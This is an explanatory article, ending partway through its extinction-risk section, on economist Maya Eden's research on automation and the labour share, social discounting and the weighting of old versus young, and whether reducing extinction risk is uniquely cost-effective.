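# Maya Eden on discounting, population and the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk

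## Eden's career, the basic concepts, and her 2018 study of automation

Maya Eden is an economist at the University of Zurich. She works on macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, and normative economics, the study of which policies are better and not only what they do. She has written about how automation divides income between workers and owners of capital, how heavily governments should discount the future, whether reducing the risk of human extinction is a uniquely good use of money, and how to value the size of a population. Philosophers usually study many of these questions, but Eden approaches them with a macroeconomist's methods. She writes down a model, fits it to data where data exist, and works out what follows.

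Eden earned a bachelor's degree at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finishing in 2011. She then spent six years on the macroeconomics and growth team of the World Bank's research group. In 2017 she moved to Brandeis University, near Boston, where she became an associate professor in 2022, and in July 2024 she joined Zurich as a professor, according to the UBS Center's *Prof. Maya Eden* page. Her own page still lists the Brandeis post, with her on leave. Her Brandeis profile also lists her as a Senior Research Affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophers and economists who study how to do the most good with limited resources, but her own page no longer does. She co-edits the journal *Economics & Philosophy* and holds a European Research Council grant for her work on population policy.

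Eden's interest in ethics grew out of her job at the World Bank, where part of her work was to estimate the economic effects of development programmes so that the Bank could decide which loans to prioritise. Roads tend to score well on average income, while cash payments to poor households do more for the poorest. Eden could calculate both effects, but she could not tell from the calculations which to prefer. She concluded that "economic policy issues are often ethical questions in disguise", as she told Simpson in *Can Fair Decisions Be Calculated?* In her view, economists often pass such questions to politicians or ethics committees, and she would rather they stated their ethical assumptions publicly.

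### The basic concepts

The usual way to write them down is a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for society by how each person fares. Eden requires such a rule to be impartial, so if Ann has 100 francs and Bob has 50, that is neither better nor worse than the reverse. She also requires that a change count as an improvement if it benefits people and harms nobody. Many rules satisfy both conditions, including the well-known total utilitarianism. It ranks outcomes by the total of everyone's welfare, so adding a person with a good life makes the outcome better.

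People use "discounting the future" to mean two different things. A generational discount rate gives less weight to people's lifetime welfare the later they are born. At 1% a year, a life that begins a century from now counts for a little over a third of one that begins today. A social discount rate gives less weight to extra *consumption* received later than to the same consumption now, and it can be positive even for a planner who counts every generation equally. Suppose consumption per person grows by 2% a year, so that it doubles in 35 years. If an extra franc is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, a franc delivered then does half the good of a franc delivered today. The social discount rate is therefore about 2%, even with a generational rate of zero.

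Calibration means choosing a model's parameters to match data or earlier estimates, then calculating what the model implies. Because a calibrated result is calculated from a model rather than measured directly, it can change a lot when an assumption changes, and Eden's study of automation contains a clear example.

### Measuring who gets the income

Eden wrote *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (2018) with Paul Gaggl, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The paper estimated how far computers had reduced the labour share in the United States, and how much better off cheap computers had made the country. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. The paper focused on information and communication technology (ICT) capital, which is the computers, software and communications equipment used in production.

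Nobody directly observes the income a computer earns, because firms mostly own their machines rather than rent them. Eden and Gaggl inferred it by assuming that a dollar invested in any type of capital earns the same return, because otherwise investors would move their money. A computer loses perhaps a fifth of its value each year, and next year's model will be cheaper, so it has to earn much more per dollar while it lasts than a building does to give the same return. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the value, price and depreciation of each type of asset. Eden and Gaggl used those figures and the total income of capital to calculate what each type earns.

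| Share of US income (%) | 1950 | 1967 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, total | 63.56 | 63.04 | 57.05 |
| Routine occupations | no data | 37.25 | 20.68 |
| Non-routine occupations | no data | 25.78 | 36.37 |
| ICT capital | 0.63 | 1.20 | 4.10 |
| All other capital | 35.80 | 35.77 | 38.85 |

Between 1950 and 2013, labour's share of income fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the share of ICT capital rose by 3.5 points and that of other capital by 3. The gain for other capital came mostly after 2001, and Eden and Gaggl's further breakdown showed that it consisted entirely of income from housing and other structures. If the rise in real estate income is unrelated to automation, computers could account for about half of what workers lost. This accounting already yields the "half" in the study's abstract, before any model is used.

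A larger share of income shifted from routine to non-routine workers than from workers to capital. Routine occupations, in which people mostly follow set procedures, are sales, office work, production, transport, construction and repair. Non-routine occupations call for judgement, creativity or dealing with people, and managers, professionals, technicians and service workers are put in this group. Routine workers' share of income fell by 16.6 percentage points after 1967 while the non-routine share rose by 10.6, so nearly two thirds of what routine workers lost as a group went to other workers.

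### The model and the world without cheap computers

Income shares alone cannot tell anyone what would have happened without cheap computers. For that Eden and Gaggl needed a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from given inputs:

$$y = k_n^{\alpha}\,\left[\eta\,\ell_r^{\theta} + (1-\eta)\,z^{\theta}\right]^{(1-\alpha)/\theta}$$

Here *y* is output per worker, *k*ₙ is non-ICT capital per worker, and ℓᵣ is the fraction of workers in routine jobs. The letter *z* stands for a bundle of ICT capital and non-routine labour, which work together and compete with routine labour. Non-ICT capital always receives the share α of income, about 35%, and η sets the weight of routine labour. The most important parameter is θ, because it determines the elasticity of substitution between routine labour and the bundle, 1/(1−θ). The fitted θ of 0.876 gives an elasticity of about 8, which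 means that when the relative price of the two inputs changes by 1%, firms change the proportion in which they use them by about 8%. Eden and Gaggl found an elasticity of only 1.4 between ICT capital and non-routine labour. In such an economy, as computers get cheaper, people move from routine jobs to non-routine ones, and some income goes to the computers' owners.

They then assume that this technology is used by a single household that lives forever, foresees future prices, and decides each year how much to consume, how much to invest and how to split its labour between the two kinds of job. The price of ICT capital relative to other output fell by about 85% over the period, and its annual depreciation rate rose from 14% to 21%. Eden and Gaggl included both trends in the model and compared the result with a scenario in which the price and depreciation rate stay at their 1950 levels.

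In the model the labour share falls by 3.5 points, from 63.1% to 59.7%. Output ends up about 14% higher and consumption about 8% higher. (In a second comparison world they froze only the price and let computers wear out faster as they really did. Output there slips by 1.5%, so the gaps are a little wider: 15% for output, 9% for consumption and 3.8 points for the labour share.)

The 3.5-point fall almost exactly matches the measured rise in ICT capital's share. This match is weaker confirmation of the model than it seems, because Eden and Gaggl chose the parameters to reproduce the trend in ICT income relative to labour income. The model's real contribution is its estimate of output and welfare.

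It also explains why earlier studies had found so little growth from computers. Standard growth accounting multiplies the growth of an input by its share of income. In the simulation, ICT's share is roughly 3% and its stock grew by close to 300%, so this method gives a contribution of 9%. But cheap computers also encourage investment in other machines and buildings, and when Eden and Gaggl counted that response, the contribution was about one and a half times as large. From 1950 to 2016 it averaged 0.17 percentage points a year, out of average growth per person of 1.73%. In the 2000s it was 0.47 points out of 0.86, more than half of all growth, though partly because growth in that decade was so poor.

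### Why 4%, and why it is an upper bound

Eden and Gaggl measured the welfare gain as the permanent rise in consumption that would compensate the household for staying in the world without cheap computers. For a household that makes its plans in 1980, this gain is about 4%, half the eventual rise in consumption.

The gap arises because the household gives up consumption early to pay for the new capital, and because the benefits come late. Consumption was hardly any higher before 1980, and the household discounts each further year by about 2.6%, so a gain thirty years away gets less than half its full weight. A household that plans from the 1950s gains much less than 4%, while one that plans from the 2000s gains more. (Consumption had already risen less than output, because more of the output goes into replacing machines.) The discount rate comes from the return on capital, as is normal in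 models of how households behave. In her next papers, Eden examined whether a government should discount in the same way.

Eden and Gaggl call the 4% an upper bound. Their model has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it loses nothing when income moves from wages to profits. It can also switch freely from clerical to managerial work. Real clerks cannot, and many own few shares in the firms that buy the software. A more realistic estimate would subtract something for retraining and lost jobs, and more if one thinks that a loss to a poorer person matters more than an equal gain to a richer one. The size of this second deduction depends on how the social welfare function weights different people, so it cannot be calculated from a model with only one household.

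However, the 4% ceiling applies only to the measured gains from cheaper computers and software, not to the gains from every kind of automation. The ICT category includes the software of industrial robots but generally not the robots themselves, which the official statistics most likely class as ordinary machinery.

### The doubt about routine pay

The elasticity of 8 is the weak point of the study, as Eden and Gaggl acknowledge. Since the late 1960s, both the number and the pay of non-routine jobs have risen relative to routine ones. If firms' demand for the two kinds of work had not changed, the growing supply of non-routine workers should have lowered their relative pay. Computers might explain the rise in pay by increasing demand for non-routine work, but ICT capital earns only about 4% of income, which is very little to have such an effect on two groups of workers who together earn 57%.

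When Eden and Gaggl treated routine and non-routine labour as separate inputs and used actual head counts and wages, the fitted θ was 1.07, but the formula does not allow values above 1. They got a usable estimate, the elasticity of about 8, only by treating all labour as one interchangeable input. This assumes that higher pay in non-routine jobs is due entirely to better workers. The two recent estimates they thought conceptually closest to theirs were 0.9, from Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), and 0.341, from Lee and Shin (2017). Estimates in an older literature on other divisions of the workforce range from slightly below zero to 12, so 8 is high but within that range.

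They solved this by letting the demand for routine work fall gradually for reasons unrelated to the price of computers. They suggest offshoring and international trade as possible reasons. With this change the model can fit the data at an elasticity as low as a quarter, but computers explain less of the fall in the labour share. Along the model's path to 2013, ICT lowers the labour share by 2.6 points if the elasticity is 8 and by only 2.0 points if it is a third. The measured fall was 6.5 points, so ICT accounts for 40% or 31% of it, and "about half" is on the high side.

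The change is more drastic for routine workers. With an elasticity below 1, cheaper computers *raise* the routine share of income in this model, because routine labour becomes scarce relative to other inputs and so earns more. Whether computers helped or hurt routine workers as a group therefore depends on the elasticity, and Eden and Gaggl admit that no good estimate of it exists. They conclude that automation is unlikely to be the only cause of the fall in routine workers' share. That seems right, and if anything understated.

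### The global labour share

The labour share also fell in many other countries. In an influential explanation, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) argued that firms had replaced workers with capital because capital had become cheaper. Eden and Gaggl (2019), in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, raised two problems with this. First, cheaper capital reduces the labour share only if firms buy so much more of it that their total spending on capital rises relative to wages. This requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, but most estimates are at or below 1. Second, the price of capital as a whole has hardly changed relative to output since the 1970s.

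Their solution was to separate ICT from other capital. The yearly cost of using ICT capital in the United States fell by about 80% after 1975, while the cost of using other equipment and buildings showed no lasting trend. ICT is only about 5% of the capital stock by value, so the fall barely affects the overall price index. But ICT replaces labour much more readily than a warehouse does. On this view, a country's labour share fell further if it used more ICT, even though the price of ICT fell everywhere.

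In a model with separate ICT and non-ICT capital, calibrated country by country, cheaper ICT explains roughly 40% of the fall in the US labour share between 1992 and 2012 and a little over a quarter of the global fall. The result barely changes when the assumed elasticity between labour and total capital varies from 0.6 to 1.3, which makes it more robust than the 2018 result. The evidence across countries is weak, though. When Eden and Gaggl split the price trends of 41 countries into ICT and non-ICT parts, the estimated link between ICT and the labour share was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with no link. The international price data also rest on the assumption that American ICT prices apply in every country.

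### What later work found about welfare

Pascual Restrepo, in a survey of research on automation, describes two opposing forces. Machines cut costs, which benefits everyone who buys the product, but they also take tasks away from the workers who used to do them. He finds wide support for both. The 2018 study includes both forces but assumes that displaced workers can move to other work at no cost. Economists have since studied what happens when they cannot, or when the job market is imperfect in other ways.

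Auray and Eyquem (2025), in *On automation, labor reallocation and welfare*, modelled the adoption of robots in an open economy where firms differ and workers have to move between jobs. They found that cheaper robots alone bring moderate long-run welfare gains, smaller than those from growth in labour productivity. Workers do not move efficiently in the model, and a small robot subsidy combined with a training subsidy would make people slightly better off. Their main conclusion bears directly on Eden and Gaggl's method. They argue that one cannot model automation simply as an exogenous fall in the price of machines, because this leaves out the rising markups and growing cost of starting a firm that hold adoption back.

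Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) studied jobs that pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union or a licence. In a competitive labour market, automation raises productivity by making tasks cheaper. When it eliminates these better-paid jobs, part of the effect is waste, because some of what the firm saves in wages is simply the worker's loss. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) describe a different loss, which arises because people learn on the job. If machines take over junior tasks and are only just good enough to be worth buying, fewer people choose careers that depend on experience, the economy later runs short of experienced workers, and output falls. If the machines are much better, output and welfare rise.

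None of these results gives a figure to subtract from the 4%, because the machines and the model economies differ. But the last two describe losses that Eden and Gaggl had ruled out by assumption, which is a good reason to treat the 4% as an upper bound.

The US labour share has continued to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of 53.0% of nonfarm business output for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). These figures cannot be added to the table above because the official series have been revised since Eden and Gaggl used them. They also don't show how much of the fall is due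 to technology.

The 2018 study does not settle that question for recent years either, because it covers computers and software only up to 2013, not present AI. Its estimates also depend on classifying jobs that need judgement or creativity as hard to automate, so there is no reason to expect them to hold for machines that do such work.

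## The social discount rate and the treatment of old and young, 2021 to 2023

Economists who advise on climate policy disagree by a factor of four about the social discount rate. In 2007 William Nordhaus proposed 6% a year, roughly what capital has earned over the long run. Nicholas Stern, who had led a review of climate economics for the British government, arrived at 1.5%, because he thought it wrong to give people less weight for being born later. Because discounting compounds, it is worth spending about $23 today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now at Stern's rate, but only about 30 cents at Nordhaus's. When a US government working group estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2013, it got $12 with a discount rate of 5% and $65 with 2.5%. John Quiggin explained in *Equity between overlapping generations* (2008) that Stern's approach supports large cuts in emissions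 now, while Nordhaus's supports a "climate-policy ramp" that leaves most of the expense for later.

Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, connected this dispute to the less discussed question of how a government should weigh the old against the young who are alive at the same time. The question became urgent during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was far more dangerous for some ages than for others. Most economists who studied the pandemic gave equal weight to everyone's wellbeing in a given year, regardless of age. Eden argued that this does not fit with Stern's view of the future because, under standard assumptions, anyone who gives more weight to future generations has to give less weight to today's elderly.

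### The standard case

Suppose that people are impatient and discount their own future wellbeing at a rate ρ per year. Let γ measure how quickly the value of an extra franc falls as people consume more. With γ = 1, the value halves when consumption doubles, as in the earlier example of a growing economy. With γ = 10, it falls about a thousandfold, so people want to consume very evenly over their lives. A planner adds up everyone's lifetime welfare, using a generational discount rate of ρˢ.

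How much good does the planner do by giving a franc to someone aged *a*? Impatience lowers its value by a factor of (1+ρ)ᵃ, because the person cares less about consumption at that age than in youth. But an older person was also born earlier, and the generational discount rate raises the value by (1+ρˢ)ᵃ for that reason. At the best allocation a franc must do the same good at every age, or the planner could gain by moving it. For two ages *a* and *a′* this gives

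$$\frac{c_{a'}}{c_a}=\left(\frac{1+\rho^s}{1+\rho}\right)^{(a'-a)/\gamma}$$

If the planner discounts generations at the same rate as people discount their own futures, which is how Eden interprets Nordhaus, the ratio is 1 and all ages should consume equally. If the generational rate is zero, nothing offsets people's impatience. With ρ = 4%, γ = 1 and a gap of 60 years, the ratio is then (1/1.04)⁶⁰, or about 0.095, so an 80-year-old should consume about a tenth of what a 20-year-old does.

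Eden's results for other values, again with a generational rate of zero, show how much depends on the two parameters:

| Individual discount rate (ρ) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Published estimates are spread over much of this table. Gourinchas and Parker (2001) put the individual rate at about 4% and γ at 0.5 or less, which implies that a 20-year-old should consume about 100 times as much as an 80-year-old. Best and colleagues (2020) combine a similar rate with a γ of 10 or more, which makes the gap modest. Hall (1988) also found a very high γ, but there consumption growth accounts for the whole interest rate, leaving no impatience to explain, so the old and young should consume equally. The figure of one tenth is therefore only an illustration, but the young should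 consume more than the old in every row except the top one.

Impatient people are better off over their whole lives if they consume more when young and less when old. A policy that shifts consumption towards the young in every period therefore raises the lifetime welfare of everybody except those who are already old when it starts. A planner who counts all generations equally will accept that loss because so many future generations benefit.

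Eden also applied the formula to three model economies, with ρ = 4% and, following Stern, a generational rate of 0.1% instead of zero. In an economy where total consumption is fixed, the generational rate affects only the split between ages. A rate of 4% looks attractive there because it makes equality optimal, while 0.1% produces the ten-to-one gap for no visible benefit. In a standard growth model, a planner using 0.1% also builds up more capital than one using 4%, and today's older people consume less as a result. Even in the long run, 80-year-olds consume less than they would under the 4% planner.

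The third economy burns fossil fuels, which reduces later productivity. With the low rate, every age group is better off from about 800 years from now, and after 2,000 years an 80-year-old consumes 13 times as much as with the high rate. A planner who always maximises the same measure of welfare cannot choose 4% for the fixed economy and 0.1% for the one with a climate problem, because the generational rate is part of the measure and does not depend on which options are available.

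### A more general argument

These results come from one formula for welfare, but Eden showed that a better formula would not remove the conflict. In her two-generation example, A is old today, while B is young today and will be old in the next period. Everyone consumes the same amount in every period of life.

Take one extra franc for A. Let *M* be the amount that would do just as much good if B received it today instead. If society does not care about age, *M* is 1, and if *M* is below 1, money does more good with the young. Next, let *R* be the number of francs that B would have to receive in old age to make up for losing one franc in youth. Then *M* francs for B today are worth *RM* francs for B in old age. So a franc for an old person today is as good as *RM* francs for an old person one period later, and the social discount rate, rˢ, is defined by exactly this comparison:

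$$1+r^s = R\,M$$

Suppose a planner is blind to both age and birth date. Blindness to age means *M* = 1, and since everyone in this economy is equally rich, blindness to birth date means rˢ = 0. Together, these imply *R* = 1. But people usually want some compensation for waiting, so B's own *R* is above 1. If B wants 1.5 francs later for each franc given up now, the planner would still consider it an improvement to take a franc from B now and return 1.1 later, although B would be worse off and nobody would gain. A non-paternalistic ranking therefore cannot be blind to both age and birth date.

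Economic growth does not change this. With 2% growth and γ = 1, a planner who ignores birth dates has a social discount rate of about 2%. Growth also raises the market interest rate, to about 6% if individual impatience is 4%. Over 60 years, the four-percentage-point gap again gives a ratio of about one tenth.

### The $6 and the $100

To apply the equation to a real economy, Eden needed a value for *R* that did not depend on a particular theory of preferences. She took it from people's behaviour. Someone who can save at the market interest rate will keep saving until a dollar now and a dollar plus interest later are worth the same. *R* is then equal to the market return, and if people want to borrow but cannot, it is higher. So the market return is a minimum for *R*, which makes it possible to calculate a maximum for *M*. Over 60 years, with market rate rᵐ,

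$$M \le \left(\frac{1+r^s}{1+r^m}\right)^{60}$$

With a social discount rate of 1.5%, giving $100 to an 80-year-old today does as much good as giving $244 to an 80-year-old in 60 years. That future 80-year-old is 20 now. At a market rate of 6%, a dollar grows to $33 in 60 years, so today's 20-year-old would rather have $7.50 now than $244 at 80. Society should therefore prefer giving $7.50 to the 20-year-old over giving $100 to the 80-year-old.

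Eden's figure of $6 comes from the approximation (1 − 0.045)⁶⁰, which is about 0.063. The exact value of (1.015/1.06)⁶⁰ is 0.074, so the maximum is a little over $7. The correction doesn't affect her argument. Smaller gaps between the two rates also matter. If the social rate is 5% and the market rate is 6%, the maximum is $57.

The limit is less restrictive over 120 years, because it then applies to the geometric average of *M* today and *M* in 60 years. Society could treat all ages equally today and still use a 120-year social discount rate of 1.5%, but in 60 years it would have to prefer giving 36 cents (about 55 cents without the approximation) to a 20-year-old over giving $100 to an 80-year-old. The implied discount rates are also odd, at 6% or more for the first 60 years and about *minus* 3% for the next 60.

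### How much depends on the assumptions

Eden assumes that all generations are the same size, but only to keep the notation simple. She also assumes that the planner can move money between ages without harmful taxes or broken pension promises. The claim that 80-year-olds *should* consume a tenth as much depends on this second assumption, and a real government would have to stop well short of that. The $7 figure does not depend on it, because it measures how valuable a small transfer would be, not whether anyone could carry it out. Old people's greater needs, such as medical care, do not undermine the argument, because people who foresee those needs save more for them and still stop saving when *R* equals the market return.

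The choice of market rate is much more important. Quiggin, commenting as John Q under the blog post *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), pointed out that government bonds had paid only 1% to 2% a year after inflation over the previous century. Shares had paid about six percentage points more, far more than standard theory can explain as a reward for risk. Quiggin thinks the bond rate is the right one. If he is right, most of Eden's conflict disappears. With a market rate of 2% and a social rate of 1.5%, the $7 becomes $74. With a market rate of 1.5%, the limit is $100 and the old need not count for less at all.

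This is a serious problem for the dollar figure, especially because people in Eden's model save by buying bonds, while Nordhaus's 6% is a return on capital. It isn't a problem for the equation. The market rate also gives only a minimum for *R*, so if people are as impatient as most direct estimates suggest, the conflict remains even when bonds pay very little.

Decker, in *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?*, gives several reasons to doubt that people are as impatient as estimates of ρ suggest. For example, people in experiments may choose money now because they cannot borrow, not because they care less about the future. That is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it does not weaken the $7 argument, where difficulty in borrowing raises *R*.

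Decker also mentions that people may die before they can enjoy their savings. Eden's model leaves this out because everyone in it dies at the same known age. As a rough correction, suppose six in ten 20-year-olds live to 80 and the rest get nothing from their savings. The $7 then becomes about $12, so this correction alone still leaves the elderly with little weight.

Decker's remaining argument is that a person's later self is partly someone else, whom the present self treats selfishly, so society should make people save more. This argument is openly paternalistic, and it avoids Eden's conclusion by dropping the assumption that a social ranking should respect people's own choices.

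### Two earlier papers with different conclusions

Before Eden, Quiggin had studied the case where old and young are alive at the same time, and reached what looks like the opposite result. Quiggin argued that a positive generational discount rate discriminates against people who are already alive. At 3% a year and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of a 50-year-old counts twice as much as that of their child and four times as much as that of their grandchild. For everyone alive to count equally, the generational rate must be zero.

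Eden replied that this depends heavily on people having no impatience. The objection is correct if one gives equal weight to how well people are living at each moment, whatever their age, because Quiggin's proof then works only when people are patient. But Quiggin adds up welfare that is already discounted for age in each period, so his proof allows for impatience. He works out an example in which each generation consumes more in youth than in old age, as in Eden's formula.

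Quiggin and Eden agree on the mathematics. Quiggin compares whole lives, and in his example every generation has the same lifetime consumption because everyone is young once. Eden asks about people who are 80 and 20 today. Someone who cares only about whole lives has little reason to be troubled that old people are poor if they were rich when young. The exception is people who are already old when the policy begins, because they were never young and rich under it.

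Eden disagrees with Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (2013) about whether market interest rates matter for the distant future. They split a transfer between two people into a part within each person's life and a part between the two births. The part within lives can cover at most a lifetime, so it hardly affects the yearly rate over several centuries. They conclude that market rates are very useful for evaluating short investments but of very little use for long ones.

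Eden splits the transfer differently. To move a dollar from a 40-year-old in 2020 to a 40-year-old in 2080, she first gives it to someone aged 20 in 2020, who keeps it until they are 40 and then passes it to a new 20-year-old, and so on. The dollar earns the market return during each 20-year wait, however long the chain. Both calculations are correct. As Fleurbaey and Zuber argue, a planner can choose any long-run rate without contradicting the market, and Eden shows what that choice implies for how the planner treats old and young along the way.

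### From an argument for market rates to a dilemma

The paper became more neutral as Eden revised it. In the working paper of the same title, Eden (2021) presented the link as a new way to choose the social discount rate. She proposed first deciding how much redistribution between ages is desirable, then calculating the rate from that. If the aim is to maximize total wellbeing in each period, the resulting rate is within a percentage point of the market rate, much closer to Nordhaus's rate than to Stern's. Her example in that version was taking $1 from a 70-year-old to give 10 cents to a 20-year-old. She added that, if people lived long enough, a low social rate would justify taking a dollar from a very old person to give practically nothing to a young one.

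In a 2022 revision, Eden calculated that in a growth model, a planner with a low generational rate would immediately cut the consumption of 70-year-olds by half and raise that of 20-year-olds by 40%. She called this a tension and allowed that such redistribution might be right.

The 2023 version does not recommend a discount rate. Eden lists four possible responses, each with a drawback. One is to accept that the young should come first, which would mean something like those cuts for people who are old now. Another is to discount future generations. At 4% a year, a life that begins a century from now would count for about 2% of one that begins today. Eden and Gustav Alexandrie assume a rate of zero in their later paper on extinction risk. A third is paternalism, which governments already practise to a small degree by subsidising retirement saving, but removing the conflict completely would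 mean overriding people's impatience completely.

The last option is to give up a single objective for all choices. A government could then treat ages equally when it divides a budget, weigh generations equally in climate policy, and let people decide about their own savings. Eden's later work on non-utilitarian ethics is closer to this option than to the other three. But the three rules contradict each other when combined. In the two-generation example, a franc for old A is as good as a franc for young B and as good as a franc for old B, yet a franc for young B is better than a franc for old B. A government that follows all three rules therefore has to say which one applies when a policy affects ages, generations and savings at once, as most large policies do.

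### Responses since 2023

The published response to Eden's article has been small, with three citations listed on EconPapers in July 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The cross-sectional implications of the social discount rate*, a blog post from November 2023, noted that the White House budget office was calling for lower discount rates, and asked whether Washington would now also spend less on the elderly and more on the young. The author clearly expected that it would not. Decker makes a similar point, noting that Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older people, take up 35% of the US federal budget. The Trump administration has since dismissed estimates of the social cost of carbon altogether, according to an article in Regulation (2025), which also finds economists no closer to agreeing on how to value the wellbeing of future generations.

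The most substantial academic reply is Buhai's *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026). In Eden's model all people of the same age consume the same amount, so "an 80-year-old" has a clear meaning. Real people of the same age differ in wealth, earnings and health. Buhai gives an example in which an extra dollar is worth 6 to the planner if it goes to a certain old person, 8 if it goes to a young person who needs money badly, and 4 if it goes to a young person who does not. Whether the planner favours the young therefore depends on which young person one picks. Dividing each number by how much the recipients themselves value the dollar reverses both comparisons.

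Eden's result does hold when the old and the young person have the same earnings prospects and value an extra dollar equally. In that case, a social discount rate below the market rate favours the younger person. Buhai then tried to extend such comparisons to whole age groups, using a calibrated model to compare people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54. Every matched pair favoured the younger person. But the pairs form separate clusters with no comparisons between them, so the overall result depends on how one scales the clusters against each other. With one scaling, the older group comes out slightly ahead. Within the largest cluster that includes both groups, the younger group comes out ahead. If any scaling is allowed, neither group can be ranked above the other.

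The $7 figure compares two people who differ only in age and birth date, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about actual programmes for the elderly. A pension increase, for example, might go to a poor widow of 80 and a tax cut to a well-paid engineer of 25.

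## The argument that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective, 2023 to 2025

If the generational discount rate is zero, a person born ten thousand years from now counts for as much as anyone alive today. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. If only people alive today count, the second outcome is much worse than the first, and the third is only slightly worse than the second. Parfit argued that if all generations count, the larger difference is between the second and the third. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the surviving 1% could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

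Many writers have since argued that philanthropists should therefore put extinction risk first. This is the long-run argument, and people still make it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture to economists, distinguishes extinction from wars and pandemics because after those "populations suffer, then rebuild".

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden asked whether the population would rebuild. Gustav Alexandrie was then at the Global Priorities Institute. Their working paper became a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in August 2025.

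Alexandrie and Eden grant the long-run argument's total utilitarianism and its premise that most lives will be lived in the far future and will be good. It follows that the value of changing the number of people depends almost entirely on how much the change raises the long-run population.

The conclusion that reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective depends on two further empirical claims, and Alexandrie and Eden argue against both. One is Recovery, the assumption that population returns to its earlier path after any catastrophe short of extinction. The other is that saving lives is the most cost-effective way to raise long-run population, ahead of alternatives such as changing norms about family size or increasing the supply of natural resources.

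### The long-term value ratio

Some risks are much cheaper to reduce than others, so a donor needs to know the cost of reducing each risk as well as how long its damage would last. Alexandrie and Eden assume that policymakers have already taken the differences in cost into account. These policymakers care only about people alive now and divide a fixed budget among many risks. Each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces it by less than the one before. If the next dollar would save more current lives spent on pandemics than on asteroids, policymakers move money to pandemics until the difference disappears.

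Let *p*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ) be the probability of catastrophe *i* when policymakers spend *m*ᵢ on preventing it. *U*ᵢ is the number of current lives if it happens, and *W*ᵢ the number of current and future lives, each as a fraction of the number without a catastrophe. At the policymakers' best allocation,

$$-p_i'(m_i)\,(1-U_i)=\lambda \quad\text{for every } i$$

where *p*ᵢ′ is the change in probability from one more dollar and λ is the same for all risks. A small donor who cares about all generations gains −*p*ᵢ′(*m*ᵢ)(1 − *W*ᵢ) from that dollar. Substituting from the first equation gives

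$$-p_i'(m_i)\,(1-W_i)=\lambda\,\frac{1-W_i}{1-U_i}$$

The fraction on the right is the long-term value ratio, the percentage of all current and future lives lost in an event divided by the percentage of current lives lost. Because λ is the same everywhere, the donor can rank risks by this ratio alone, without knowing how likely they are or what it costs to prevent them.

Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is exactly 1. Now suppose that the last $1 million spent on either extinction or a catastrophe that kills 10% of people saves 100 current lives on average. For this to be true, the money must reduce the probability of the smaller catastrophe by ten times as much. If the 10% loss is permanent, the two uses of the money are equally good for the future. If population recovers within a few generations, preventing the smaller catastrophe does almost nothing for the distant future,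 and extinction risk is the better choice. Recovery therefore puts every other catastrophe below 1. (A passage in a forum summary by Alexandrie has this the wrong way round.)

The derivation only works if policymakers spend something on every risk. It also assumes that they would not cut their own spending when a donor contributes.

### A pandemic that kills half of humanity

Suppose a pandemic kills half the world's population and leaves every machine, building and field intact. This is a pure population shock. Each survivor now has twice as much capital to work with, which would raise wages by about 26% at first in the production function Alexandrie and Eden use. Living standards seem to have risen after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much and whether the deaths were the reason. Population growth after the shock depends on how the survivors decide how many children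 to have.

Survivors may instead follow social norms about family size and ignore wages. In that case, they have as many children as they would have had anyway, and population stays at half of what it would have been. The ratio is 1 for this pandemic and for a catastrophe of any other size. This also reverses Parfit's comparison, because a catastrophe that kills 99% of people destroys 99% of the future, and killing the rest adds only one more percentage point.

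In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit population. After the pandemic, each survivor has more land and other resources, so survivors are richer and have more children until population returns to its ceiling. If that takes 200 years and humanity lasts a million years, the pandemic reduces the number of future lives by about 0.005% and its ratio is about 0.0001. Alexandrie and Eden call any model with a binding resource limit Malthusian. People in such a model need not live at the edge of starvation, although Malthus believed they would.

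The third model is the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility. A parent's utility is

$$u_t=c_t^{\sigma}+\alpha\,n_t^{1-\epsilon}\,u_{t+1}$$

where *c* is the parent's own consumption, *n* is the number of children and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the utility of each child. The parameter α measures how much parents value having children, while σ and ε determine how quickly extra consumption and extra children lose their value. Each child costs some goods and 16% of the parent's working time.

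Survivors of the pandemic are richer and can afford more children, which economists call the income effect. But their wages are also higher, so time away from work costs them more, which leads them to have fewer children. This is the substitution effect. Because no fixed resource brings population back to its old level, a temporary rise or fall in births can change population permanently.

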